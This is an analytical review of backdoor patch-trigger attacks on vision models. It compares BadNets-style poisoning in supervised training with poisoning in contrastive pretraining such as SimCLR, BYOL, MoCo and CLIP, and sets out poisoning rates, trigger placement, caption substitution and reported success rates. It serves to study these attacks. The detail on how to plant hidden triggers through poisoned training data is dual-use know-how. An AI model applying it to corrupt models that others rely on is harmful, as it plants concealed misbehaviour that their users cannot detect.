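# Why patch triggers from supervised learning work poorly in self-supervised vision training, and what has been tried instead

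## Patch triggers, contrastive pretraining and how attacks are scored

A backdoor attack on an image classifier plants a hidden behaviour in the model during training. The trained model classifies ordinary images correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The simplest trigger is a fixed patch, a small block of pixels that is identical in every image the attacker has altered. Since 2017, such patches have worked well against classifiers trained on labelled images. Many vision systems now start instead with an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its feature vector) and learns from unlabelled images by contrastive pretraining. Adding the same patch to some of those unlabelled images has a weaker and less consistent effect.

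### The patch attack on labelled images

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out the basic attack on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network classified 99.5% of the digits correctly when trained on clean images. To plant a backdoor, they stamped copies of a random share of the training images with one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every clean image. They labelled these copies as a digit of their choice, so a stamped "1" might be labelled "5", then added them to the training set and retrained the network. At test time they stamped the same pixel or pattern on digits the network had never seen.

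They repeated this for all 90 ordered pairs of true digit and false label. In the worst case, the network gave the false label to all but 0.09% of the stamped test digits. Its error on clean digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points, so testing it on clean images would not have revealed the attack. The attack also worked on photographs of road signs. With a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

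Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in the digit network responded specifically to the backdoor pattern. The road-sign network had no such filters, but groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. In both networks, training had produced a detector for the patch and tied it to an output label. The digit attack still succeeded when stamped images made up 10% of the training set. That poisoning rate (the share of training images that the attacker has altered) is much higher than in the contrastive experiments, which commonly use 1% or less.

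### What the false label contributes

The attack just described uses dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered images carry labels that do not match their content. For example, a photograph of a dog might have a patch in one corner and the label "bird". The training set also holds thousands of unpatched dogs labelled "dog", so the dog's features are evidence against the label "bird", and only the patch distinguishes this image from the other dogs. The patch is also the only cue shared by several hundred patched images drawn from many classes, so a network that learns to use it lowers its error on all of them at once. These images also have a large effect on the weights because, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, the usual training losses give more weight to inputs that the network currently gets wrong.

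In clean-label poisoning, the attacker patches only images that already belong to the target class, the class that triggered images are meant to be assigned to. A patched bird keeps the label "bird", and because the network can predict that label from the wings and beak, learning the patch helps it very little. Turner and colleagues tested this by restricting the BadNets attack to images of the target class. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack passed 50% success for only one class. They then altered the target-class images slightly before applying the patch, either by blending them towards another class with a generative model or by adding adversarial perturbations (small pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier). This made the objects harder to recognise, so the patch became easier to learn than the objects.

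Attackers have good reasons to accept this handicap. Turner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned with false labels. When they inspected the roughly 300 images with the highest loss, they found about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were plainly mislabelled. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) adds that dirty-label attacks assume the attacker has access to the labelling process, which many attackers would not have. However, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks are known to need higher poisoning rates and still succeed less often.

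Someone who poisons unlabelled images has no false label to exploit, like a clean-label attacker, and that similarity alone suggests a plain patch would work poorly. But in clean-label poisoning the patched bird still has the correct label "bird", so the training loss connects the patch to the class, if only weakly. The loss in contrastive pretraining contains no classes, so any connection between the patch and the target class has to arise from the images themselves.

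### One image through contrastive pretraining

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the easiest contrastive method to follow. From each training image, such as a photograph of a dog, SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies, called views. For each view it cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture, stretches it back to full size and mirrors it half the time. It then changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue 80% of the time, turns the picture grey 20% of the time, and blurs it half the time. One view may show the whole dog in odd colours while the other shows a grey, blurred ear.

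The encoder turns each view into a feature vector, which has 2,048 numbers in the standard version. A small network called the projection head compresses this vector to 128 numbers, and the loss compares the compressed vectors. Training adjusts the weights so that the two views of the dog get similar vectors and views of other photographs get different ones. After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

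Labels are used only in the next stage. In the usual test, the user freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on its feature vectors for labelled images. In the backdoor experiments these images are clean, so the classifier is never trained on triggered images. For the attack to work, the encoder must already map a triggered image of, say, a bus to a feature vector that the classifier will assign to the target class.

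Contrastive pretraining uses far more severe augmentation, or random alteration of the images, than ordinary supervised training. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops from one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, which lets the network match views by colour while learning little about objects. Distorting the colours prevents this. In their tests, raising the colour distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength increased the accuracy of the later classifier from 59.6% to 63.2%, whereas the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. A tight crop can miss a patch trigger altogether, and blurring or recolouring changes what is left. Patches face the same problem in supervised training, where Turner and colleagues repeated their pattern in all four corners so that it would survive crops and flips, but the milder augmentation there does less damage.

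### The loss function

SimCLR and several related methods use a loss known as InfoNCE. In the notation of Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, its value for one view $x$ is

$$
\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^{\top} f(x^{+})/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(f(x)^{\top} f(x^{+})/\tau\right) + \sum_{x^{-}\in \mathcal{N}_x} \exp\left(f(x)^{\top} f(x^{-})/\tau\right)}
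$$

Here $x$ and $x^{+}$ are two views of the same image and form a positive pair. $\mathcal{N}_x$ is a set of views of other images, and each $x^{-}$ in it forms a negative pair with $x$. The function $f$ is the encoder (in SimCLR, the encoder together with its projection head), with its output scaled to length one. The product $f(x)^{\top} f(x^{+})$ is therefore the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant the user sets, and smaller values magnify differences in similarity. The logarithm is natural.

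For example, let $\tau$ be 0.5 and let there be two negatives, each with similarity 0.1 to $x$. If the positive pair has similarity 0.9, the fraction is about 0.71 and the loss is about 0.34. If the positive pair's similarity is also 0.1, the fraction drops to one third and the loss rises to about 1.10. Training can lower the loss by making the two views of an image more similar or by making other images less similar to $x$. Real training runs use many more negatives. SimCLR takes them from the other images in the same training batch, so a batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 negatives for each positive pair.

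The negatives also prevent collapse, in which the encoder produces the same vector for every image, matching all positive pairs perfectly but making the vectors useless. Two widely attacked methods use no negative pairs, though this literature usually calls them "contrastive" too. BYOL, introduced by Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, runs two copies of the network. The online copy receives one view of an image and, through an added predictor, is trained to match the target copy's output for the other view. Gradient updates change only the online copy, and the target copy's weights are a slow moving average of the online copy's weights. Grill and colleagues hypothesized that BYOL avoids collapse because the predictor and the slow average together encourage the online copy to encode more and more information.

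*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed that the slow average is unnecessary. Its method, SimSiam, passes both views through the same encoder. A predictor transforms the output for one view, and a stop-gradient operation treats the output for the other as a constant, so no correction flows back through that side. With the stop-gradient, a linear classifier on the encoder reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without it, the outputs collapsed and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance. Removing the predictor also gave 0.1%. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) later traced SimSiam's avoidance of collapse to "de-centering", a part of the gradient that counteracts the tendency of all feature vectors to drift towards a common centre.

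### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave names to the two pressures in the contrastive loss. Since every feature vector has length one, the vectors lie on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. Alignment is the closeness of the two views of an image on that sphere. Uniformity is the even spread of all images over it. They measured the two with

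$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}} \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert_2^{\alpha},
\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}} \, e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert_2^{2}}
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $p_{\text{pos}}$ the distribution of positive pairs, $p_{\text{data}}$ the distribution of single samples drawn independently, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ ordinary distance, and $\alpha$ and $t$ positive constants. Lower is better for both. The first is an average distance between matching views. The second is large when many unrelated images sit close together.

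Their main theorem concerns the contrastive loss as the number of negatives, $M$, grows without limit. After subtraction of $\log M$, the loss approaches a sum of two terms:

$$
-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\left[f(x)^{\top} f(y)\right]
\;+\;
\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^{-}\sim p_{\text{data}}}\, e^{f(x^{-})^{\top} f(x)/\tau}\right]
$$

The first term is smallest exactly when matching views have identical features. The second is smallest when features are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere, provided some encoder can achieve that. On a finite training set, no encoder can fully meet both conditions, because perfect alignment maps all views of an image to a single point and leaves gaps elsewhere. Real encoders therefore trade one off against the other. The theorem covers losses with negative pairs. BYOL and SimSiam have no such second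 term, and in attack papers on those methods, "uniformity" refers more broadly to whatever keeps the features from collapsing.

Alignment and uniformity can conflict on a poisoned image. Alignment pulls together two views of a patched bird, and the patch is one of the features they share if it survives in both. Uniformity pushes that bird away from every other image, including other patched birds. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a SimCLR batch of 4,096 images contains about 41 patched ones, and the loss treats each as a negative for the others even though they share the patch. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* that this weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

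### Two kinds of attacker

Most research on contrastive backdoors assumes an attacker who can only contribute images. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar et al., 2021), which reported the first patch attack on this kind of training, describes someone who posts altered images on the web and waits for a data-collection script to pick some of them up. The scenario is plausible because researchers had by then trained an encoder on a billion public Instagram images, too many to inspect by hand. This attacker cannot set labels, because there are none, and cannot influence the choice of network, the augmentation or the length of training.

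Attackers usually patch only images of the target class, so that the patch and the class occur together. This requires some knowledge of that class. Li and colleagues give their attacker a small number of target-class images drawn from the same distribution as the training data, while Sun and colleagues allow the attacker to gather such images from public sources. Patching only the target class also caps the poisoning rate at that class's share of the dataset. A 1% rate means patching every target-class image in a balanced dataset of a hundred classes, but only a tenth of them in one with ten classes, so attacks with equal poisoning rates on different datasets are not necessarily equivalent.

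A much stronger attacker trains the encoder, or tampers with a finished one, and then distributes it. BadEncoder is the best-known attack of this kind. Sun and colleagues consider such attacks less practical because they require access to the victim's training, but that objection is weaker where people download ready-made models, as Gu and colleagues found many did in 2017. The original BadNets attacker was also of this stronger type. Gu and colleagues imagined a dishonest contractor who trains the model for a client, and in some runs they adjusted the training settings to make the network converge. Later authors often use "BadNets" to mean only the combination of a patch and a false label, and leave the training to the victim.

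### Scoring an attack

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the final classifier gets right, and a successful attack leaves it close to that of an unpoisoned model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$
\Pr\left[\,h(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\,\right]
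$$

with $h$ the trained classifier, $T(x)$ the test image $x$ after the attacker has added the trigger, $t$ the target class and $y$ the true class. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, since a correct answer on those would otherwise count as a hit.

A classifier that guessed at random would score about 10% with ten balanced classes and about 1% with a hundred, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the number of classes. Sun and colleagues report almost exactly these values for unpoisoned models: between 9.97% and 10.37% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and between 0.89% and 1.12% on two datasets with a hundred classes each. But the models were not guessing, since their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 90%. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would assign only about 1% of the non-target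 images to the target class. The reported 10% therefore suggests that the count included images of the target class itself. If so, a reported 20% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to roughly 11% of the non-target images, assuming the target-class images are all still classified correctly. The difference shrinks as the success rate rises, and it hardly matters with a hundred classes.

Saha and colleagues instead report false positives, the number of patched images from other classes that the classifier puts in the target class. Their main test set is the validation images of ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 images per class. Excluding the target class leaves 4,950 images, and the attack success rate is the number of false positives divided by 4,950. For MoCo v2, a contrastive method with negative pairs, the average over ten combinations of target class and trigger was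 461 false positives at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a success rate of about 9%. The unpoisoned encoder produced 23 on the same patched images, or about 0.5%. Poisoning therefore increased the errors twentyfold, but the classifier still put more than 90% of the patched images outside the target class.

Accuracy on patched images is a poorer measure of an attack's success, because a patch covers part of the picture and lowers accuracy even when there is no backdoor. The unpoisoned MoCo v2 encoder's accuracy fell from 49.9% on clean images to 47.0% on patched ones.

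## Comparisons of the same patch with and without labels

Measuring how much less effective a patch is without labels requires two training runs on the same patched images, one supervised and one contrastive. Saha and colleagues did only the contrastive run, which shows how effective the patch is in unlabelled images and how widely that varies. A matched comparison followed in 2023, and its results depend heavily on the dataset and patch size.

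### Patches in unlabelled images

Saha and colleagues made each trigger by enlarging a random 4×4 grid of coloured pixels to 50×50. They pasted it at random positions on half the training images of one ImageNet-100 class, about 650 images or 0.5% of the dataset. They then pretrained a ResNet-18 encoder for 200 epochs and trained a linear classifier on a clean, labelled 1% of the training set. They did this for ten target classes, each with its own trigger, and for three contrastive methods: MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, a relative of BYOL that also pulls each view towards its nearest neighbours in feature space.

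The table shows how many of the 4,950 patched test images from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class, with the attack success rate in brackets. The last column comes from a repeat in which the classifier had labels for 10% of the training set.

| Method | Unpoisoned encoder, mean | Poisoned encoder, mean | Weakest of the ten pairs | Strongest of the ten pairs | Poisoned encoder, mean with 10% labels |
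|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 (0.5%) | 461 (9%) | 96 (2%) | 1,480 (30%) | 606 (12%) |
| BYOL | 15 (0.3%) | 1,442 (29%) | 289 (6%) | 3,682 (74%) | 1,872 (38%) |
| MSF | 13 (0.3%) | 830 (17%) | 14 (0.3%) | 2,520 (51%) | 1,491 (30%) |

The patch had a much stronger effect on BYOL than on MoCo v2. Poisoning increased BYOL's mean number of false positives more than 90-fold. But when the classifier had 1% of the labels, it assigned at most 30% of the patched images to the target class on average. Giving the classifier more clean labels made the attack stronger for all three methods.

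Individual results varied very widely around the averages. BYOL's success rate was 6% for the target "vacuum cleaner" and 74% for "gas mask". Because each class had its own trigger, the experiment cannot separate the influence of the class from that of the pattern. Neither the class nor the pattern explains the spread alone, because the pairs that worked well with one method often worked poorly with another. The gas-mask pair produced BYOL's best result but one of MoCo v2's weakest (235 false positives). "Tabby cat" was the best target for MoCo v2 but produced only 35 false positives with MSF. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so some of the variation may be chance.

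Counting only the images classified as the target can also miss damage. With MSF and "Rottweiler" as the target, the poisoned encoder put 14 patched images in that class and the unpoisoned one put 15 there, so by this measure the attack failed completely. But accuracy on the patched images was 38.8% with the poisoned encoder and 53.9% with the unpoisoned one. Poisoning had made the patch cause more errors, but the misclassified images went to other classes. Similarly, in a Rottweiler attack on MoCo v2 with the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the five classes that received the most misclassified images were all dog breeds.

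The patch had little effect on three other forms of self-supervised training. After poisoning, average false positives rose from 47 to 58 for Jigsaw, which learns by putting shuffled image tiles in order, and from 49 to 63 for RotNet, which learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated. They rose from 13 to 82 for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. None of these methods trains the network to produce similar features for two views of the same image, and Saha and colleagues suspect that this is why the patch had little effect. The evidence is suggestive at best. Jigsaw and RotNet reached only about 20% accuracy on clean images, so their features may have been too poor to link a patch to any class. For the masked autoencoders, the researchers retrained the whole network on clean labelled images, which could itself have weakened the backdoor.

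The attack also weakens quickly as the poisoning rate falls. At 1%, where every image of the target class is patched, MoCo v2 averaged 1,683 false positives, or 34%. Halving the rate to 0.5% cut the average by more than half, to 461. This may be because no target-class images are clean at 1%, whereas half are at 0.5%. The count kept falling at lower rates, and at 0.05%, or about 65 patched images, it was almost the same as for an unpoisoned encoder.

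### The matched comparison

Li and colleagues put a 5×5 patch at a random position on 1% of the training images, all from the target class. They then trained one ResNet-18 on this poisoned set with supervised learning and another with contrastive learning. The supervised network received the true labels, which makes this a clean-label attack. The researchers stopped supervised training after 20 epochs and ran contrastive pretraining for 500 so that the resulting classifiers would be about equally accurate on clean images.

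In this test on CIFAR-10, the patch worked at least as well without labels as with them. It succeeded 31.5% of the time with supervised training. With contrastive pretraining, it succeeded 33.2% of the time for SimCLR, 49.2% for BYOL and 53.1% for MoCo.

The exact contrastive figures are uncertain. In a separate test of patch size, Li and colleagues report 57.0% for SimCLR, 34.6% for BYOL and 45.6% for MoCo with the same 5×5 patch on the same dataset, which moves SimCLR from last place to first. The 53.1% for MoCo and its accompanying clean accuracy of 80.6% are also identical to the figures that an earlier paper by much the same group gives for SimSiam, so one of the two papers probably names the wrong method. All six contrastive figures are still above the supervised 31.5%, so the absence of a gap on CIFAR-10 does not depend on which set is right.

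The result may depend on the short supervised training. After 20 epochs, the supervised network had a clean accuracy of 81.4%, well below what a ResNet-18 normally reaches on CIFAR-10. Matching the accuracies is a reasonable way to make the comparison fair, but a victim who trains with labels would usually train for longer, and the experiment does not show how well the patch would work in that case.

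The supervised patch did far better on the two datasets with 100 classes, succeeding 83.7% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 84.2% on ImageNet-100. Li and colleagues report no contrastive results for the patch on these datasets. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, provides the nearest substitute. It used a patch of the same size, also at random positions and at 1% poisoning, as a baseline for the group's own attack, CTRL. The patch succeeded 4% to 6% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 6% to 10% on ImageNet-100. If the two papers are comparable, the gap on these datasets is more than 70 percentage points, even though the supervised attacker used no false labels.

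The share of the target class that carries the patch probably explains much of the difference between the datasets. At a 1% poisoning rate, nine tenths of the target-class images on CIFAR-10 have no patch, so the supervised network still has to learn what the object looks like. On CIFAR-100, the same rate puts the patch on every target-class image and no others, so the patch alone is enough to predict the label. A contrastive encoder cannot take this shortcut because it trains without labels.

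### Patch size

In the matched comparison, Li and colleagues also found a gap on CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32×32 pixels, once the patch got bigger. As patch size increased, the attack's success rate climbed quickly and then stayed near 100% with supervised training, but rose and then collapsed with contrastive pretraining.

| Patch | Share of the image | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
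| 1×1 | 0.1% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5×5 | 2.4% | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10×10 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15×15 | 22.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20×20 | 39.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The single-pixel trigger has no effect, since its success rate of about 10% is what an unpoisoned model scores on this dataset. The large patches score near zero, far below that baseline, so they must have pushed images away from the target class. A bigger patch is easier to see in any crop, so success should have kept rising with patch size if visibility were the only obstacle. Augmentation that cuts off or blurs the patch therefore cannot fully explain why it works poorly.

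These results allow a rough estimate of how much of the usual gap comes from false labels. The usual comparison is between the near-perfect attack of Gu and colleagues, which relied on false labels, and the weak results in unlabelled images. The contrastive attack differs in both its lack of false labels and the kind of model trained. For a small patch on CIFAR-10, losing the false labels seems to account for the whole drop in attack success, because a supervised attack with true labels reaches only 31.5% and contrastive pretraining does no worse. This fits the finding of Turner and colleagues that a plain patch with true labels rarely passes 50%. When the patch is large, or when it covers the whole target class, a supervised attack with true labels succeeds and a contrastive one mostly fails, so the gap in those cases comes from the training method. The estimate is rough because none of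 these comparisons includes a falsely labelled patch at the same size and poisoning rate.

### Why later reruns disagree

The 2022 paper on CTRL and a paper by Sun and colleagues, which proposes an optimized trigger, reran the patch to compare it with their new attacks. Both placed the patch at random positions and poisoned 1% of the training images. The table shows that their results often disagree. Each model's accuracy on clean images is in brackets.

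| Dataset | Method | Success in the CTRL paper | Success in Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 33.2% (79.4%) | 20.8% (90.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 46.2% (80.3%) | 17.0% (91.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 53.1% (80.6%) | 12.9% (91.1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 4.2% (46.3%) | 33.6% (61.1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 6.3% (49.4%) | 41.6% (62.1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | SimSiam | 4.9% (50.7%) | 10.2% (62.5%) |
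| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 10.2% (40.7%) | 6.2% (71.3%) |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 7.6% (43.3%) | 13.9% (77.4%) |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 5.5% (38.9%) | 13.1% (72.3%) |

The papers differ most in percentage points on CIFAR-10 with SimSiam (53.1% in the CTRL paper, 12.9% in the later one). The largest relative difference is on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, where the later paper's 33.6% is eight times the CTRL paper's 4.2%. The CTRL results suggest that the patch works fairly well on CIFAR-10 and is nearly useless on CIFAR-100, while the later results suggest the opposite.

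Sun and colleagues found that their rerun of CTRL also differed from the published results, and they attribute this to the victim's training code. Their encoders were about ten percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10, and they argue that a real victim would choose the more accurate version. The patch experiments differed in training in the same way, but accuracy alone cannot explain the pattern, since the patch was weaker on CIFAR-10 and much stronger on CIFAR-100 with the better encoders.

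The two papers differ in several other ways:

- **Training length.** Sun and colleagues trained for 800 epochs in the CIFAR-10 experiment whose length they state. The group behind CTRL used 500 in its 2023 paper. A longer run gives an encoder more time to learn the patch, but also more time to learn the objects.
- **Temperature.** For SimCLR, Sun and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2 in that same experiment, against 0.5 in the 2023 paper. They found their own trigger very sensitive to this setting.
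- **Final classifier.** The CTRL paper trained a small two-layer network on the features. Sun and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the class of the training images closest to it in feature space. A patched image that sits between two classes could fall on different sides under the two rules.
- **Target class.** Sun and colleagues attacked "truck" on CIFAR-10, "apple" on CIFAR-100 and "nautilus" on ImageNet-100. The 2023 paper by the CTRL group always attacked class 0, which is "airplane" on CIFAR-10 but also "apple" on CIFAR-100. If the group made the same choice in 2022, the target class might explain part of the disagreement on CIFAR-10 but none of it on CIFAR-100.

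Augmentation is unlikely to explain the disagreement over CIFAR-100, because Sun and colleagues copied the list of augmentations from the CTRL paper. Neither paper changed the remaining settings one at a time for the patch, so the cause has not been established.

On ImageNet-100, both reruns had lower success rates than the original attack. For BYOL, Saha and colleagues reported a mean success rate of 29% with 0.5% of the images poisoned, while the reruns got 7.6% and 13.9% with twice as many. Some of the gap in the CTRL paper comes from using a smaller patch relative to the image. Its experiments shrank the images to 64×64 pixels and used a 5×5 patch, which covers 0.6% of the image. The original 50×50 patch covers about 5% of an image at the usual input size of 224×224, so the rerun would have needed a patch of about 14×14 to keep the same proportion. Patch size strongly affected the results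 on CIFAR-10, so a rerun with an eighth of the relative patch area is not a faithful copy of the original attack.

Results also depend on the target class. Each rerun appears to report one target class per dataset, whereas the original figure is a mean over ten. BYOL's success rate was below 8% for two of the ten pairs and below 20% for five. A rerun result of 7.6% or 13.9% on one class is therefore compatible with the original results and is weak evidence about the average.

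The introduction to the CTRL paper makes a more straightforward error in citing Saha and colleagues for a success rate of at most 2% on ImageNet-100. Only three of their 30 combinations of method, target and trigger had a rate that low, and even MoCo v2, the method with the lowest mean, averaged 9%. The rate also exceeded 2% in every case in the CTRL paper's own rerun of the patch on ImageNet-100. The figure may come from the test on the full ImageNet, where MoCo v2 with 0.1% poisoning put 1,013 patched images in the target class, or 2.0% of the 49,950 validation images from other classes. The unpoisoned encoder put 52 there, so even in that test poisoning increased the errors nearly twentyfold.

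Sun and colleagues also list results for MoCo, but these cannot be right as printed. They include a 90.88% success rate for an unpoisoned encoder, and the 91.27% given for the patch is the same number the paper gives elsewhere for their own attack on SimCLR.

Both reruns come from researchers who wanted to show that a new trigger beats the patch. They had good reason to tune their own attack but little reason to look for the patch size, target or training settings that would suit the older one. This does not imply bad faith, and Sun and colleagues say they followed the official code in at least their CIFAR-10 experiment. Still, the baseline figures are better read as results for one configuration than as the most a patch can do. Across the original experiments and the reruns, the success rate of a randomly placed patch in contrastive pretraining ranges from almost nothing to 74%. The low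 average and large spread are well established, but no single number for the size of the gap is.

### Captions in place of labels

Patch triggers sometimes work in contrastive training. Contrastive image-text models such as CLIP learn from pictures and their captions. One network encodes the image, another encodes the caption, and the loss pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The trained model can then do zero-shot classification, which means classifying a picture without further training, by comparing the picture's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest.

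Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, used an ordinary 16×16 checkerboard patch to attack a model trained on images and captions. They stamped the patch on assorted training images and paired each with a caption from elsewhere in the dataset that mentioned the target class, such as "basketball". With 300 such pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions, a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the patch succeeded about half the time in zero-shot classification over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained 32 models for each poisoning rate they tested, so this figure rests on far more training runs than the figures for image-only pretraining.

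The caption here has the same effect as a false label. Nothing in the original picture justifies placing its vector close to "basketball", so the patch is the only feature that can lower the loss on all the poisoned pairs. The patch was also always in the upper left corner, where it is almost useless in image-only pretraining. After poisoning, pairs of images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs.

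A caption still gives the attacker less control than a label. Training can reduce the loss on a poisoned pair by moving the image's vector towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's vector towards the image's. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, because changing how the model encodes all of them is harder than changing how it encodes one patch.

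Later work on image-text models kept the same basic method. *CleanCLIP* (2023) put triggers on 1,500 random images from the same dataset (0.05% of it) and, in all but one of its attacks, replaced their captions with ones for the target class. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) also assumed that the poisoned images were random and had misleading captions, and that they made up at most 0.15% of the data.

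Comparing these results with image-only pretraining by percentage of poisoned data can exaggerate the difference, because the caption dataset is so large that 0.01% of it is 300 images. The 0.05% at which the patch stopped working for Saha and colleagues was only about 65 images, and they had already suggested that a few hundred might be enough in a larger dataset. With captions, the patch had about 50% success with 300 patched images, compared with 9% with 650 for MoCo v2. That is still a large difference, although the two experiments also used different networks and training data.

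The patch's success also depends on how the model is used after training. Carlini and Terzis found that the patch could fool the zero-shot classifier even when it failed against a linear classifier trained on the same encoder's features. The 50% success rate was measured on the zero-shot classifier, which may be easier to attack than the separately trained classifiers used in all the image-only experiments.

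## Controlled experiments on where the trigger appears

The reruns' results conflict partly because many settings changed at once. A few experiments hold the training fixed and change only where the patch appears: its position in the image, the number of views that contain it, or the image classes that contain it. These experiments give the best evidence on how a patch takes effect in contrastive pretraining.

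### How often a crop keeps the patch

A patch can influence the encoder only through the crops that contain it. A random 16×16 crop of a 32×32 image, the size used in CIFAR-10, can start at 17 places across and 17 down, which makes 289 possible crops. Only one of these contains all of a 5×5 patch in the lower-right corner of the image, while 144 contain all of a 5×5 patch in the centre.

Contrastive methods crop the two views independently, so the chance that both contain the whole patch is the square of the chance that one does. The last row of the table averages over the 784 positions where a 5×5 patch fits in the image.

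| Position of the patch | Whole patch in a given view | Whole patch in both views | Whole patch in exactly one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-right corner | 0.3% | 0.001% | 0.7% |
| Centre | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Random | 18% | 5% | 26% |

The CTRL experiments on CIFAR-10 poisoned 500 images and ran for 500 epochs, so the encoder received 250,000 pairs of views from poisoned images. At the rates in the table, both views would contain the whole patch in about 62,000 of those pairs if the patch were in the center, 13,000 if it were placed randomly and 3 if it were in a corner.

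Real crops vary in size, which makes a corner patch more likely to survive. In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues used crops covering 20% to 100% of the image. If those crops were square and their areas evenly distributed, a corner patch would survive whole in about 8% of single views and 0.6% of pairs, mostly in crops that include nearly the entire image. A central patch would survive whole in 93% of views and 87% of pairs.

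The encoder may also be able to recognise a patch from only part of it. Every 16×16 crop overlaps the central patch, but only 25 of the 289 overlap the corner patch. The corner remains by far the worse position under either relaxation.

### A patch held in the corner

Li and colleagues suspected that augmentation was damaging the randomly placed patch, so they fixed it in the lower-right corner and left the rest of the attack unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell to 10.5% for SimCLR, 11.2% for BYOL and 10.7% for SimSiam, compared with 33% to 53% for random placement. The rate for unpoisoned encoders was between 9.9% and 12.2%, so the corner patch had no measurable effect. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the corner patch's success rate was between 1.1% and 1.3%, which is about chance with 100 classes.

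The crop calculation predicts this result, but the experiment both put the patch where most crops miss it and kept it in the same position in every image. Varying the position could itself help, for instance by teaching the encoder to recognise the patch anywhere. Testing a patch fixed in the centre would separate the two explanations, because it should beat random placement if survival in crops matters most. The CTRL paper illustrates a central patch but reports no attack with one.

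Cropping also cannot be the only obstacle, because in the patch-size test larger patches eventually stopped working, even though they are easier to see in any crop.

### A patch in only one of the two views

Random cropping often leaves the patch in one view and removes it from the other. The attack may work because the loss pulls the view with the patch towards the view of the same bird without it, so that over many repetitions the patch's features move towards those of birds. If so, pairs with the patch in only one view would account for most of the attack's effect.

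Saha and colleagues tested this account with MoCo v2. For each poisoned image, they gave the patched version to one of the method's two branches, chosen at random, and the clean version to the other, so the patch could never appear in both views.

In another condition, they kept these one-sided pairs and also patched another 0.5% of the training images, from random classes, in both branches. The extra images encouraged the encoder to learn what the patch looks like without favouring any class, while the one-sided pairs could still connect the patch to the target class.

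| Training condition | False positives | Attack success rate | Accuracy on patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 23 | 0.5% | 47.0% |
| Usual attack | 461 | 9.3% | 42.5% |
| Patch in one view only | 52 | 1.1% | 47.2% |
| Patch in one view only, plus patched images from random classes | 47 | 0.9% | 47.5% |

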